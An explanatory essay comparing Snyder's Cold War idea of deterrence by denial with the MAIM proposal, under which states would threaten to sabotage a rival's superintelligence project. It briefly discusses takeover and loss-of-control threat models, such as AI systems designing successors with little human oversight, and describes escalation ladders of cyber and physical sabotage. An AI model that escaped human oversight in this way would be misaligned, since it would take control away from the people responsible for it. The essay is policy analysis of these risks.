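# Deterrence by denial and the sabotage of a rival's AI development

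## What Glenn Snyder meant by deterrence by denial

Deterrence by denial is the attempt to keep an enemy from attacking by convincing it that the attack would fail. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the idea in 1959, when Western governments worried most about a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Some writers on AI strategy now apply the term to threats to disable a rival country's AI project, as in the proposed regime of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would respond to a bid for AI dominance with sabotage. In that case, the rival has not invaded anyone and may not plan to attack. Whether disabling its project still counts as denial depends on what Snyder's concept included and which parts of it made an attack less likely.

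### The problem of massive retaliation

Snyder distinguished denial from punishment in a January 1959 Princeton research monograph, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*. In *Deterrence and Defense*, Snyder (1961) made the distinction part of a wider theory of national security, with criteria for balancing deterrence against the ability to fight off attacks.

Both works responded to a practical problem. Soviet ground forces in Europe far outmatched NATO's. In January 1954 the Eisenhower administration announced that it would compensate with "massive retaliation", the threat to answer a large Soviet invasion with American nuclear weapons. The threat was easy to believe while the Soviet Union could not hit American territory. After 1955 it began to deploy bombers that could do so, and in October 1957 it launched Sputnik. European governments came to doubt that an American president would risk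 American cities on their behalf. Yamashita traces this doubt through the alliance's planning in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. If the threat to retaliate had become less credible, governments needed to know what ground forces could add to it.

Deterrence by punishment threatens an attacker with harm beyond the contested objective, even if the attack succeeds. The invader might take the province but lose its own cities. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, called this the power to hurt and distinguished it from the older military task of seizing and holding things. Deterrence by denial lowers the enemy's chance of getting what it wants from the attack. Snyder defined it in 1960 as requiring forces that can "block the enemy's military forces from making territorial gains" (quoted in Zilincik and Sweijs, *Beyond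 deterrence*, 2023).

Snyder conceded that nobody could draw an "absolutely sharp distinction" between the two functions. An army that blocks an invasion also kills invaders and wrecks their equipment, so it increases the attacker's losses as well as the chance that the attack fails. But a state can have much of one and little of the other, as NATO did in the 1950s.

### Deterrence and defence

Snyder separated deterrence from defence just as firmly. Deterrence acts on the intentions of the enemy's leaders, and a military force has deterrent value to the extent that it makes enemy moves less likely. If deterrence succeeds, nothing visible happens. Defence begins once deterrence has failed. In a sentence that Yamashita quotes, it "reduces the enemy's 'capability' to damage or deprive us". Its benefit is that less territory and fewer lives are lost.

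In earlier periods governments seldom had to choose between deterring an attack and defending against it, because the same weapons did both. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Snyder's 1961 book, the long-range bomber and then nuclear weapons changed this. A bomber fleet aimed at an enemy's cities may deter its leaders from invading. If they invade anyway, bombing the cities does not by itself drive their army out of the captured territory, and it invites retaliation in kind. A defender that relied on punishment then has to either carry out a threat that has already failed to deter or let it lapse.

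Troops, anti-tank weapons and fortifications along the frontier don't create this problem for the defender. They discourage an attack because they can resist it, and the defender has every reason to use them once the attack comes. For example, India had stationed troops along its Himalayan border with China, in difficult mountain terrain where any Chinese advance would turn into a battle of attrition. China attacked anyway in September 1967. According to Zilincik and Sweijs, the Indian troops successfully defended the border even though they had failed to deter the attack, and the Chinese army withdrew without making any inroads.

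Punishment forces have some defensive value too. A strike on the aggressor's homeland may hit the railways and depots that supply its army, and some weapons, such as multi-role fighters and cruise missiles, can be used for either punishment or denial (Nakao 2019, *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*). But punishment forces contribute mainly before a war, by deterring it, and this divided the allies. Snyder later observed that Europeans, whose countries would have been the battlefield, had always preferred pure deterrence to preparations for fighting after it failed.

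### The aggressor's calculation

Snyder's account of the aggressor's decision has four factors. All of them are the aggressor's own estimates, which may be wrong:

- the value it puts on the objective
- the cost it expects to suffer from each response the defender might make
- the probability of each response, including no response at all
- its chance of winning the objective under each response

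These fit into one formula. Let *V* be the value of the objective. For each possible response *i*, let *pᵢ* be its probability, *wᵢ* the aggressor's chance of winning if the defender responds that way, and *cᵢ* the cost to the aggressor. Then:

**Expected value of attacking = Σ pᵢ × (wᵢ × V − cᵢ)**

The sum runs over all the responses, whose probabilities add up to one. Deterrence succeeds when the result is lower than the value the aggressor puts on the status quo. Denial mainly lowers *w*, and punishment mainly raises *c*. Nakao uses a simpler version of this comparison, in which the aggressor multiplies the benefit of winning by its probability, subtracts the cost of fighting, and compares the result with its payoff from the status quo.

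Some formulas in the field blur the difference between denial and punishment. In one that Yamashita takes from the political scientist Alexander George, deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where *p* is the probability of retaliation, *C* and *R* are the cost and the estimated damage to the aggressor, and *B* is its benefit from the attack. The formula assumes that the aggressor gets *B* only if the defender does not respond. This fits a defence that never fails, but not punishment, since a state can suffer terrible retaliation and still keep the land it took. Snyder avoided this problem by giving the aggressor a separate chance of winning under each possible response.

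### An invasion in numbers

Suppose a state is thinking of seizing a neighbour's border province, which it values at 100. Staying at home is worth zero to it. It sees a 10% chance that the neighbour will not fight, in which case the province comes free. Otherwise the neighbour resists with weak local forces, and the aggressor expects a 70% chance of winning and losses worth 30:

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 100 − 30) = 10 + 36 = **46**

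The attack looks profitable. Now let the neighbour build a stronger local defence that cuts the aggressor's chance of winning the fight from 70% to 10%, and leave every other number alone:

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 100 − 30) = 10 − 18 = **−8**

The attack no longer pays, although the fighting would cost the aggressor no more than before. (In practice a stronger defence would raise the cost as well, which pushes the figure lower still.)

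In the retaliation case, the local defence is weak again, but the neighbour also threatens to bomb the aggressor's cities, causing damage worth 500. The bombing would add to the harm from the local fighting without affecting who holds the province. If *r* is the overall probability that the neighbour carries out the threat, the expected value of attacking is 46 − 500*r*. At a probability of 20%, that is −54, which deters the aggressor much more strongly than the local defence did. At 5%, it is 21, and the aggressor attacks. The break-even probability is 9.2%.

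| Case | Chance that the aggressor takes the province | Its expected cost | Expected value of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak local defence | 73% | 27 | 46 |
| Strong local defence | 19% | 27 | −8 |
| Weak defence, 20% chance of retaliation | 73% | 127 | −54 |
| Weak defence, 5% chance of retaliation | 73% | 52 | 21 |

The first column of figures shows the difference between deterrence and defence. If the aggressor miscalculates and attacks anyway, the neighbour with the strong local defence loses its province about one time in five, while the neighbour that relied on retaliation loses it nearly three times in four, whether or not it strikes the aggressor's cities in return.

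Deterrence by punishment also depends heavily on the probability that the defender will retaliate, which is uncertain. In a table that Yamashita prepared from the 1959 monograph, the probability of a response is generally low for punishment and high for denial. A defender hesitates to use hugely destructive weapons against an enemy that can reply in kind, but it hardly hesitates to shoot at troops on its own soil. The expected damage is high for punishment and low for denial, and an aggressor can estimate it more easily for denial. Because retaliation is doubtful, the aggressor's opinion of the defender's nerve can decide whether the threat of punishment deters.

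Neither method deters an aggressor that wants the objective badly enough. If the value of the province doubles to 200, the expected value of attacking rises to 11 against the strong local defence and to 19 against the 20% threat of retaliation. The value of not attacking matters just as much. An aggressor that expects to lose 10 by doing nothing will prefer an attack with an expected value of −8. In Nakao's model, the defender does not know how its opponent values the status quo, so war remains possible even when the defender has arranged its forces as well as it can.

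Snyder's factors also affect one another, because troops on the frontier change the aggressor's estimate of the chance of nuclear retaliation. American soldiers stationed on the border as a tripwire were too few to stop an invasion, but their presence made it more believable that Washington would use nuclear weapons if they were attacked. If such a tripwire raises the probability of retaliation from 5% to 10%, the figure in the example falls from 21 to −4. A local force strong enough to prevent a quick seizure also makes retaliation more believable, because few people believe a threat to retaliate over land already lost.

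In Yamashita's summary of Snyder, building NATO's ground forces up to 40 divisions would strengthen the nuclear threat, but a larger build-up would weaken it by suggesting that NATO wanted to avoid carrying it out. European governments had this worry in the 1960s, when the Kennedy administration asked them for bigger conventional forces. A government therefore cannot assume that adding denial to punishment will strengthen deterrence.

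In Nakao's model, how a state should divide its money between denial and punishment depends on how much each additional unit adds. The defender's chance of winning depends on its forces relative to the aggressor's, raised to a power greater than one, so the stronger side gets a disproportionate advantage. In his numerical example, the aggressor has 2 units of force and the power is three. One unit of denial then gives the defender an 11% chance of winning, two units give 50%, three give 77% and four give 89%. The second unit adds the most and later units add progressively less, while each unit of punishment adds the same harm to the aggressor. A defender with fewer than about 1.5 units does best to spend everything on punishment. Between 1.5 and 2.9 units, it should spend everything on denial, and above that it should stop adding denial and put the remainder into punishment. Nakao places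 North Korea in the weakest group, Germany, Italy and Japan in the middle, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council at the top.

The model assumes that punishment always follows an attack, so it leaves out Snyder's main concern, that the defender might not go through with it. Multiplying the harm from punishment by a realistic probability that the defender carries it out makes denial the better choice in a wider range of cases.

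There is more theory about deterrence by denial than evidence from actual conflicts. Nakao cites two empirical studies that found denial more effective than punishment. But it is hard to show that a particular defence caused an enemy to hold back, because the attack did not happen. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *Deterrence by Denial*, a 2021 collection of essays, faults the chapters on Israeli and Japanese missile defence for describing the defences without connecting them to an enemy's decision to abandon an attack.

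### What Snyder took for granted

An invasion across a land border has features so ordinary that Snyder had little need to argue for them.

The attack is easy to recognise because troops cross a line, and both governments know which side moved. In The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015), physical contact with an invading enemy sets the defending forces in motion, so the trigger is hard to misread. The enemy can also see from the position of those forces what it must not do. Schelling made this point about the Western garrison in Berlin, whose presence in the city left hardly any doubt about what it was there to resist.

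The defender also holds something that the aggressor wants and does not have. In the example the province belongs to the neighbour at the start, and if deterrence succeeds it still does at the end. An aggressor that gives up its plan keeps everything it owned before, including its army. Denial in this form costs the other side an opportunity and takes nothing away from it, so a state with no designs on the province has nothing to fear from the guns that protect it. (It may fear them anyway if it suspects they are there to cover an advance.)

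The defender builds its fortifications, announces what it will protect, and does nothing more until the aggressor moves. Defense Priorities (2025), an American foreign policy think tank, still defines deterrence in terms of coercive means "held in reserve". This restraint matters because, as Schelling explains in *The Art of Commitment*, a threat gives the opponent a choice only if it comes with an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" must also mean that the gunman will hold his fire if the other man stops. A static defence gives this assurance without words, and each day without an attack confirms it. Without such an assurance, an enemy that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to hold back and may decide to strike sooner.

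Some scholars doubt that denial involves a threat at all. John Sawyer, in a chapter of the 2021 collection, prefers to call it dissuasion. A retaliatory threat describes what the defender will do later if the enemy misbehaves, whereas a fortified frontier is already in place and affects an attack's chances of success whether or not anyone issues a warning. Snyder kept the word deterrence because he was interested in the effect on the enemy's decision, and by that definition a wall can deter as well as a warning can. Sawyer's objection still helps explain why denial has fewer credibility problems, because the enemy can inspect most of what it needs to believe.

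### Preemption, prevention and compellence

Snyder's account of denial doesn't cover force that a state uses before its enemy has attacked. Strategists classify such force by how close the enemy's attack is. A preemptive attack is a first strike made in the belief that the enemy is about to attack. Zilincik and Sweijs give as a clear case Israel's opening of the Six-Day War against Egypt and Syria in 1967, launched to head off a coordinated assault by its neighbours. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later, when no attack is under way or about to begin. Their example is the Bush administration's 2003 war against Saddam Hussein's Iraq, whose stated purpose was to stop him from developing and using weapons of mass destruction. Both wars count as denial under the broader definition that Zilincik and Sweijs propose, though neither involved forces waiting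 to block a territorial advance, as denial does in Snyder's account.

Compellence is Schelling's word for using threats or force to make an opponent do something, such as stop or undo what it is already doing. In June 1945, for example, French troops were occupying part of the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied plans. They left after President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until they did.

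Schelling distinguishes compellence from deterrence by who has to make the first move. A driver who parks across a road deters other cars from passing and leaves their drivers to decide whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car out of the way has to get up speed and convince the other driver that he cannot stop, which is harder and more dangerous for both. Compellence needs a deadline, because the opponent could otherwise put off complying forever, while a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. The side making the demand also has to be clearer about what would satisfy it. "Stay where you are" is clear enough, but "go back" doesn't specify how far, and the opponent has to trust that a second demand will not follow.

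A threat can fall between deterrence and compellence. If the opponent is already engaged in the unwanted activity, such as overflights, a blockade or support for insurgents, a threat meant to deter it from continuing has some features of compellence. The opponent now has to change its behaviour, not just refrain, and the side making the threat may have to act first to be believed. Schelling thought this manageable when the activity was as distinct as a spy flight, which either takes place or does not. He saw more trouble with subversion, because outsiders could hardly observe it, agree on what it consisted of, or tell whether it had stopped.

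## How AI strategy writing came to describe sabotage as denial

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They present MAIM as a form of deterrence, but the phrase "deterrence by denial" does not appear in their executive summary, their chapter on MAIM or their answers to frequently asked questions. A critic applied it to the proposal about a month later. They have sometimes called the threatened sabotage preventive and sometimes preemptive, although strategists use those words for different kinds of first strike.

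### The two dangers in a rival's project

The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. Hendrycks (2025) reproduced the paper's executive summary in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, his post launching the paper on the forum LessWrong. According to the argument, a state that builds superintelligence endangers other states whether or not it manages to control the AI.

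A state that keeps control of its superintelligence could come to dominate its rivals. Hendrycks thinks it might gain a "strategic monopoly on power", though he concedes that this would probably require overcoming mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other in return. He calls that a high bar, but a superintelligence might make it possible by inventing weapons that render a rival's nuclear forces useless. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the paper, emphasize speed more than any single weapon, since the leading state could develop and field one breakthrough after another before anyone caught up. They add that rivals such as Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

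The other danger is that the state loses control of its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja consider an intelligence recursion the most plausible route to dominance, because a country a few months ahead could use AI researchers working at machine speed to leave everyone else behind. The same process would let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, so the state that started it might not be able to control the result, and even its allies would have reason to worry.

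The word denial fits one of these dangers better than the other. A dominant state might later attack or coerce its rivals, and they could at least try to make that attack fail. A loss of control would be an accident, so there would be no hostile plan to defeat. Preventing it is closer to stopping a neighbour from running an unsafe reactor than to defending a border. However, the case for MAIM does not need both dangers. One reader of the launch post saw it as an advantage that governments only have to believe superintelligence is possible, and can still doubt that anyone would lose control of it.

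### The escalation ladder

Under MAIM, a state that detects a destabilising AI project responds with what the authors call a maiming attack. They arrange the possible responses on an escalation ladder, a Cold War term for a series of steps of increasing severity:

1. espionage, to learn what the rival is building and how far it has got
2. covert sabotage of the project
3. open cyberattacks on it
4. physical attacks on the facilities it depends on
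5. broader hostilities, which threaten things that have nothing to do with AI

An escalation ladder gives the rival a chance to back down before the damage becomes severe. It also suits an attacker that can only find out how well the milder steps work by trying them. David Abecassis gives both reasons in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state can use early interventions to show its discomfort and its willingness to go further and, if all other communication has failed, to tell the rival that it has crossed a line.

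States would therefore carry out some of the lower steps while making the threat. Snyder's frontier garrison could influence an enemy for decades without firing a shot. A state that sabotages a rival's project as a warning has already used force. It also wants the rival to stop something the rival is already doing, so the threat is partly what Schelling called compellence.

The ladder also needs a trigger. In a post on X that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expected such a recursion to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. The paper's appendix also lists highly sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology among the capabilities it treats as critical. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, as a threshold because they find the term too empty to shape anyone's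 expectations, but they don't think deterrence needs a precise threshold. They point out that American generals have suggested they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has seemed eager to test that threshold, though it is undefined.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the resulting standoff could be stable but would need maintenance. They want states to explain their escalation ladders to one another in advance, build AI infrastructure far from population centres, and give outsiders some visibility into their datacentres. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation, which would leave those projects somewhat exposed. In Snyder's example, strengthening the local defence was the least threatening thing a government could do, but under MAIM, protecting datacentres too well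 gives rivals reason for alarm.

### The claim that MAIM already exists

*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM partly as a description of the world, but the strength of this claim varies. According to the paper's abstract, MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. According to the launch version of the executive summary, states are "already approaching" a dynamic similar to MAD. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME the same week as the paper, predicts that such a dynamic "may soon" arrive and will become the default.

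Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states have the motive and means to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Intelligence agencies already spy on rival technology and cyber commands already prepare to disrupt it, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. Frontier AI projects make good targets because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large facilities that are hard to hide, and most AI companies have weak security. Improving security would take time and effort that a company in a race would rather spend on its models. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks opposes an American "AI Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence because he expects rival states to sabotage it destructively.

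This argument suggests that governments could probably interfere with one another's AI projects and that some are probably preparing to. It does not show that any government has decided to do so at a particular threshold, or that its rivals expect it to. Deterrence depends on what the rivals expect. Abecassis asks why nobody yet sees threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Covert sabotage might go unnoticed, but a threat has to reach the government it is meant to deter. He leaves open what circumstances would lead the United States or China to start making such threats.

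Abecassis's experience of tabletop exercises, in which players act out government decisions, gives the claim some support. In the two he describes, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly, which slowed the projects without halting them. He warns that this is a limited sample, and players do not bear the consequences of an attack.

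Other writers have restated the proposal with differing degrees of certainty. The host of a podcast from Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, introduced an interview with Hendrycks by describing a regime in which great powers "might sabotage each other's AI advances", which presents sabotage as an option that rivals would have to take into account. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, contains a stronger reading, a prediction that countries "will forcibly prevent rivals from racing".

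### From "preventive" to "preemptive"

The authors' words for the sabotage have varied from one text to the next, as has the role they give to threats.

| Text | Date | What states do about a rival's project |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* | March 2025 | They "may preventively sabotage" it |
| TIME article | March 2025 | They pose a "threat of preemptive sabotage" |
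| Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* | March 2025 | They "threaten or employ preventive sabotage" |
| Later version of the executive summary | After the launch | They "may threaten to sabotage" it "for deterrence" |
| Hendrycks and Khoja | September 2025 | They "threaten to preemptively sabotage" it |

The revision of the executive summary changed what states do. In the launch version, states that want to survive may sabotage competing projects. This sentence is under the heading "Deterrence", but it describes states using force, and deterrence results only because other states foresee this and hold back. In the later version, states make a threat to deter, which fits the heading, and the word "preventively" is gone. The newsletter that introduced the paper to the Center's readers covers both possibilities, describing states that threaten or employ sabotage to "deter or disrupt"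 a project.

"Preventive" and "preemptive" were both in use in the week of the launch, so Hendrycks and Khoja did not introduce "preemptive" in September to answer their critics. They did use it more firmly then than before, writing that MAIM "represents AI preemption" and comparing it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme.

Strategists call an attack preemptive only when the attacker believes the enemy is about to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja do appeal to imminence, since their states would sabotage projects they perceive as imminent threats to their survival. But the imminent event in their account is a rival gaining sole possession of superintelligence, whether or not that rival has planned an attack. They reason that no state could trust a rival with so much power, so sole possession would itself be the threat. This argument is about what a rival could do later, which is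 the usual reason for preventive attack, so on this point the launch version of the summary used the more accurate word.

The September essay applies "preventive" to war instead. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer "outright preventive war" if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. They offer MAIM as a way to make such a war less likely. The essay thus calls sabotage preemptive and war preventive, although both would respond to the same fear of a rival's future power. Strategists distinguish preemption from prevention by timing, but the sabotage and the war differ in how much violence they involve.

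The language of retaliation was also inconsistent. The TIME article said that the United States must make clear that destabilising projects "will provoke retaliation". Retaliation ordinarily follows an injury, but here it would follow the building of a project. The article's preceding paragraph had called the same response preemptive.

### Do the authors advocate attacks?

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. They argue that rational states that cannot see into each other's projects would escalate anyway, perhaps too early and on bad information. They say MAIM would make this "default regime of unstructured preemption" more orderly by adding agreed escalation ladders, talks about thresholds, and inspections. Critics at the research organisation RAND called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".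 Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this mistook self-defence for aggression, and argued that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war.

That is a defence of organising a threat, and the authors recommend backing it with more than diplomacy. The TIME article called on the United States to expand its capacity for cyberattacks and its surveillance of rival AI programmes. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation on its own, disruption "would clearly be warranted". They say that a state which hardens its project and refuses to negotiate would confirm its belligerent intentions, and other states could then justifiably consider "sober next steps". They recommend preparing and threatening attacks, and defend carrying one out if a rival begins a recursion, but they don't call for an attack on any existing project.

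The paper's forecasts are difficult to separate from its recommendations, as sympathetic readers have noticed. The LessWrong moderator who curated the launch post praised its candour about strikes on datacentres, but was unhappy that it presented things its authors wanted as inevitable while also arguing for them, which looked to him like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. Varun Krovi, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Center's advocacy arm, called the paper "not a theoretical exercise" but "a call to action". A government that followed the paper's advice would help to create the conditions the paper predicts. This is not necessarily a fault, because nuclear deterrence also depended on governments announcing and rehearsing what they would do. But if states have to be persuaded to build and maintain MAIM, the case for it cannot rest entirely on its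 being the default.

Two years earlier, in a 2023 article for TIME, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He meant force to be used to enforce a shared rule against a country that broke it. MAIM in its minimal form needs no treaty, and each state decides for itself when a rival's project has become intolerable. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the resulting pressure will later lead to verified agreements.

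### Who calls it denial

Abecassis explicitly applied Snyder's category to MAIM in April 2025. He used a general account of deterrence from sources such as *Understanding Deterrence*, by the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr, and separated denial from punishment much as Snyder did. His classic example of denial is sending weapons to an ally so it can better resist an attack. His example of punishment is threatening economic sanctions in response to an invasion.

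Abecassis then turns to *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns any state that seeks an AI monopoly to assume that competitors will "maim their project before it nears completion". He classes this as deterrence by denial because he takes the unwanted action to be progress on a destabilising AI project. Sabotage makes that progress less likely to succeed, so it denies the builder what it wants from building. In Snyder's formula, sabotage would lower *w*, the chance of winning the objective, which here is a working superintelligence.

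Calling sabotage "denial" therefore depends on treating the construction of an AI system as the act to be deterred. In Abecassis's own example of arming an ally, that act is an attack, and the weapons do nothing to a country that does not attack. He does not discuss this difference, because his purpose is to test whether MAIM would work. The label is useful for that test because, if the threat works by making the project fail, the main question is whether sabotage could make it fail. He doubts that sabotage could do more than delay it.

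Abecassis applies the denial label to only part of the escalation ladder. He holds that broader hostilities count as deterrence by punishment, because they would damage things outside the AI project. A government might escalate that far because sabotage had proved too weak to deter, but he also identifies a problem that could push it there sooner. The paper predicts that the threat of maiming will give states the leverage to demand inspections, so that they need not rely on spying alone to decide when an attack is justified. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state could not convincingly threaten to attack at a certain threshold unless it could already see when the rival reached it. He suggests that the state would instead have to threaten something it could identify without inspections, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI. He notes that this would be a form of blackmail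 that states have reason to resist, and that it appears to have no precedent.

Other writers have described the same arrangement without choosing between Snyder's categories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, also of MIRI, sets out four ways governments might handle advanced AI. In one, called "Threat of Sabotage", countries use sabotage and deterrence to slow AI development. The name covers both attacks that states carry out and attacks they only threaten. Barnett and Scher instead want governments to build the means to restrict dangerous AI development internationally and then agree to halt it.

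Hendrycks does use the verb "deny" in his launch post when discussing AI chips. He distinguishes efforts to "deny compute to terrorists" (compute is the processing power that AI needs) from efforts to keep it from powerful states. The paper concentrates on the first because, he argues, powerful nations can deter one another, while terrorists and other non-state groups cannot be robustly deterred. Withholding chips is a clear case of denying a capability, and Hendrycks turns to it where he thinks deterrence will not work. In September, he and Khoja come closest to Snyder's term when they remark that rivals would hardly accept a voluntary halt on development without a robust mechanism to "detect and deny violations".

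### A threat that does not rest on retaliation

Hendrycks and Khoja nevertheless describe a mechanism very close to the one Abecassis had called denial. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had objected that MAIM lacks features that made MAD work. Under MAD, a country that launched its missiles could be sure of devastating retaliation, and everyone would know who had fired first. Under MAIM, a state whose AI project broke down might not know whether anyone had sabotaged it, or who.

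In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja reject the standard of comparison. They write that "MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation", because states would disrupt a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, without waiting for an attack. For the same reason, they argue, it matters little whether the victim can identify the saboteur. A government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it, whoever causes the failure.

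Threatening sabotage avoids the problem NATO had with massive retaliation, which was that the defender might gain nothing by carrying out the threat. A state that disables a rival's AI project benefits directly from doing so, as a garrison does when it shoots at invading troops. This makes the threat easier to believe, though the rival may still doubt that the sabotage would succeed or that the state would accept the risk of war.

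Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution fits the lower steps of the escalation ladder better than the top one. If a state answered a recursion with hostilities against assets unrelated to AI, the threat would work through the harm it caused, and the rival would need to know who was causing it and what would make them stop. Hendrycks and Khoja also rely on escalating interventions to pressure a determined rival into changing its behaviour, which is hard to do anonymously. Their claim therefore holds for sabotage that makes a project fail, which is the part of the proposal that Abecassis called denial.

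## Whether disabling a capability is still denial

Abecassis could describe sabotage as deterrence by denial because he treated building an AI system as the act to be deterred, whereas Snyder had an invasion in mind. A series of small steps connects the two cases, and at each step the defender can plausibly claim to be stopping a threat. The steps are easier to see with a missile than with an AI project.

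### One threat from research to arrival

A state might develop a missile that can destroy its neighbour's main port. Its engineers would first research the design. The state would then possess working missiles, deploy them within range of the port, decide to fire one and launch it, and the missile would reach the port. The neighbour could try to stop the threat at any of these six stages.

When the missile arrives, gun batteries around the harbour may destroy it, or spare docks elsewhere may make the loss of the port less serious. Earlier, while the missile is in flight, an interceptor can shoot it down. In all these cases the neighbour makes an attack fail after it has begun, which is what denial originally meant.

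Suppose instead that the neighbour acts after the decision to fire but before the launch, with a cyberattack that disables the missile on its launcher. Military planners call such operations "left of launch" because they fall to the left of the launch on a timeline. The neighbour now uses force first and has to infer the decision to fire from signs such as fuelling. If it has read the signs correctly, it is still defeating an attack, and the operation is preemptive.

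The same cyberattack could come a month earlier, when the missiles are in range but the leaders who own them have not decided to fire and may never do so. The neighbour uses the same software and breaks the same launcher, but it is now removing the ability to attack rather than making an attack fail, because nobody has ordered one. The earlier stages are even further from an attack. A strike on the factory destroys missiles that nobody has deployed. Sabotage of the research stops a missile that does not yet exist, in a programme that might have failed or run out of money on its own.

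| Stage | How the neighbour might stop the threat | Usual name | Is there an attack to defeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Sabotage the laboratory or its design software | Preventive sabotage | No |
| Possession | Bomb the factory or the store | Preventive strike | No |
| Deployment | Strike the launch sites | Preventive strike, or preemptive if firing seems imminent | Only if the order is about to come |
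| Decision | Disable the missile on its launcher | Preemption | Yes, if the neighbour has read the signs correctly |
| Launch | Shoot the missile down in flight | Interception | Yes |
| Arrival | Defend the port at close range, keep spare docks | Local defence, resilience | Yes |

The attack therefore stops being part of the case somewhere between the decision and the deployment. Outsiders cannot easily tell exactly where, because leaders decide in private and crews fuel missiles for exercises as well as for wars. But the cases at either end still differ.

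The difference matters most to states that would never have fired. Suppose ten states develop such a missile and two of them would eventually use it. A neighbour with interceptors uses force only against those two, but one that sabotages the research uses force against all ten, because at that stage it can't tell which of them would fire. Eight of the states it attacks would never have attacked it, though it may think this worthwhile if the missile is terrible enough.

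An AI training run comes even earlier than the missile research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says states will disable threatening projects "rather than wait for a rival to weaponize a superintelligence". The sabotage would come before the weapon, because a state that had trained a superintelligence would usually still have to use it to design weapons, then build and deploy them, and decide to attack.

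Software can shorten this sequence, however. Hendrycks and Khoja include "comprehensively destructive cyberweapons" among the things a superintelligence might produce, and a state could use those without a factory or launch sites. Research, possession and deployment might all take place in one building within a few days. The decision to attack would still be a separate event, but rivals would have much less time to notice it.

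### Comparing the two senses

We can use the stages to compare the original sense of denial, in which a defender makes an attack fail, with the extended sense, in which a state stops a rival from acquiring the means to attack.

| | Denial of an attack | Denial of a capability |
|---|---|---|
| What the target loses | Its chance of gaining from the attack | The means of a possible attack, along with any peaceful uses |
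| What triggers force | The enemy's attack | An estimate of the rival's progress |
| Where the force falls | Usually on the defender's own or contested ground | Inside the rival's country |
| Who uses force first | The attacker | The state that made the threat |
| Is the target already doing the thing to be stopped? | No | Often yes, which makes the threat partly compellence |

Location is the least important of the five differences. In The American Interest's account of classic denial, the defender inflicts costs "during the act of aggression, in the place that it occurs". But wartime denial has often extended beyond that place. Zilincik and Sweijs cite NATO's plan in the 1980s to hold the front line against the Warsaw Pact while aircraft bombed enemy reinforcements on their way to the front. They also cite a 2015 proposal to give NATO's frontline states weapons for striking supply lines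 inside Russia during a war. Both plans involve strikes deep in enemy territory, but only after the enemy has invaded.

The difference over who uses force first is harder to explain away. A garrison can wait because it works best after the enemy has moved, but according to the argument for MAIM, a saboteur that waits until the rival has a superintelligence has probably lost. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of nuclear deterrence for this reason. He holds that mutual assured destruction depended on neither side being able to get away with a first strike, whereas MAIM makes first strikes part of the system.

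The target's losses also differ. An invader that gives up its plan still has its army, but a state that loses its most advanced AI project also loses whatever it hoped to gain in medicine, energy or industry, none of which would have harmed its neighbours directly. This loss is smaller in the missile example because a missile programme has few uses besides firing missiles.

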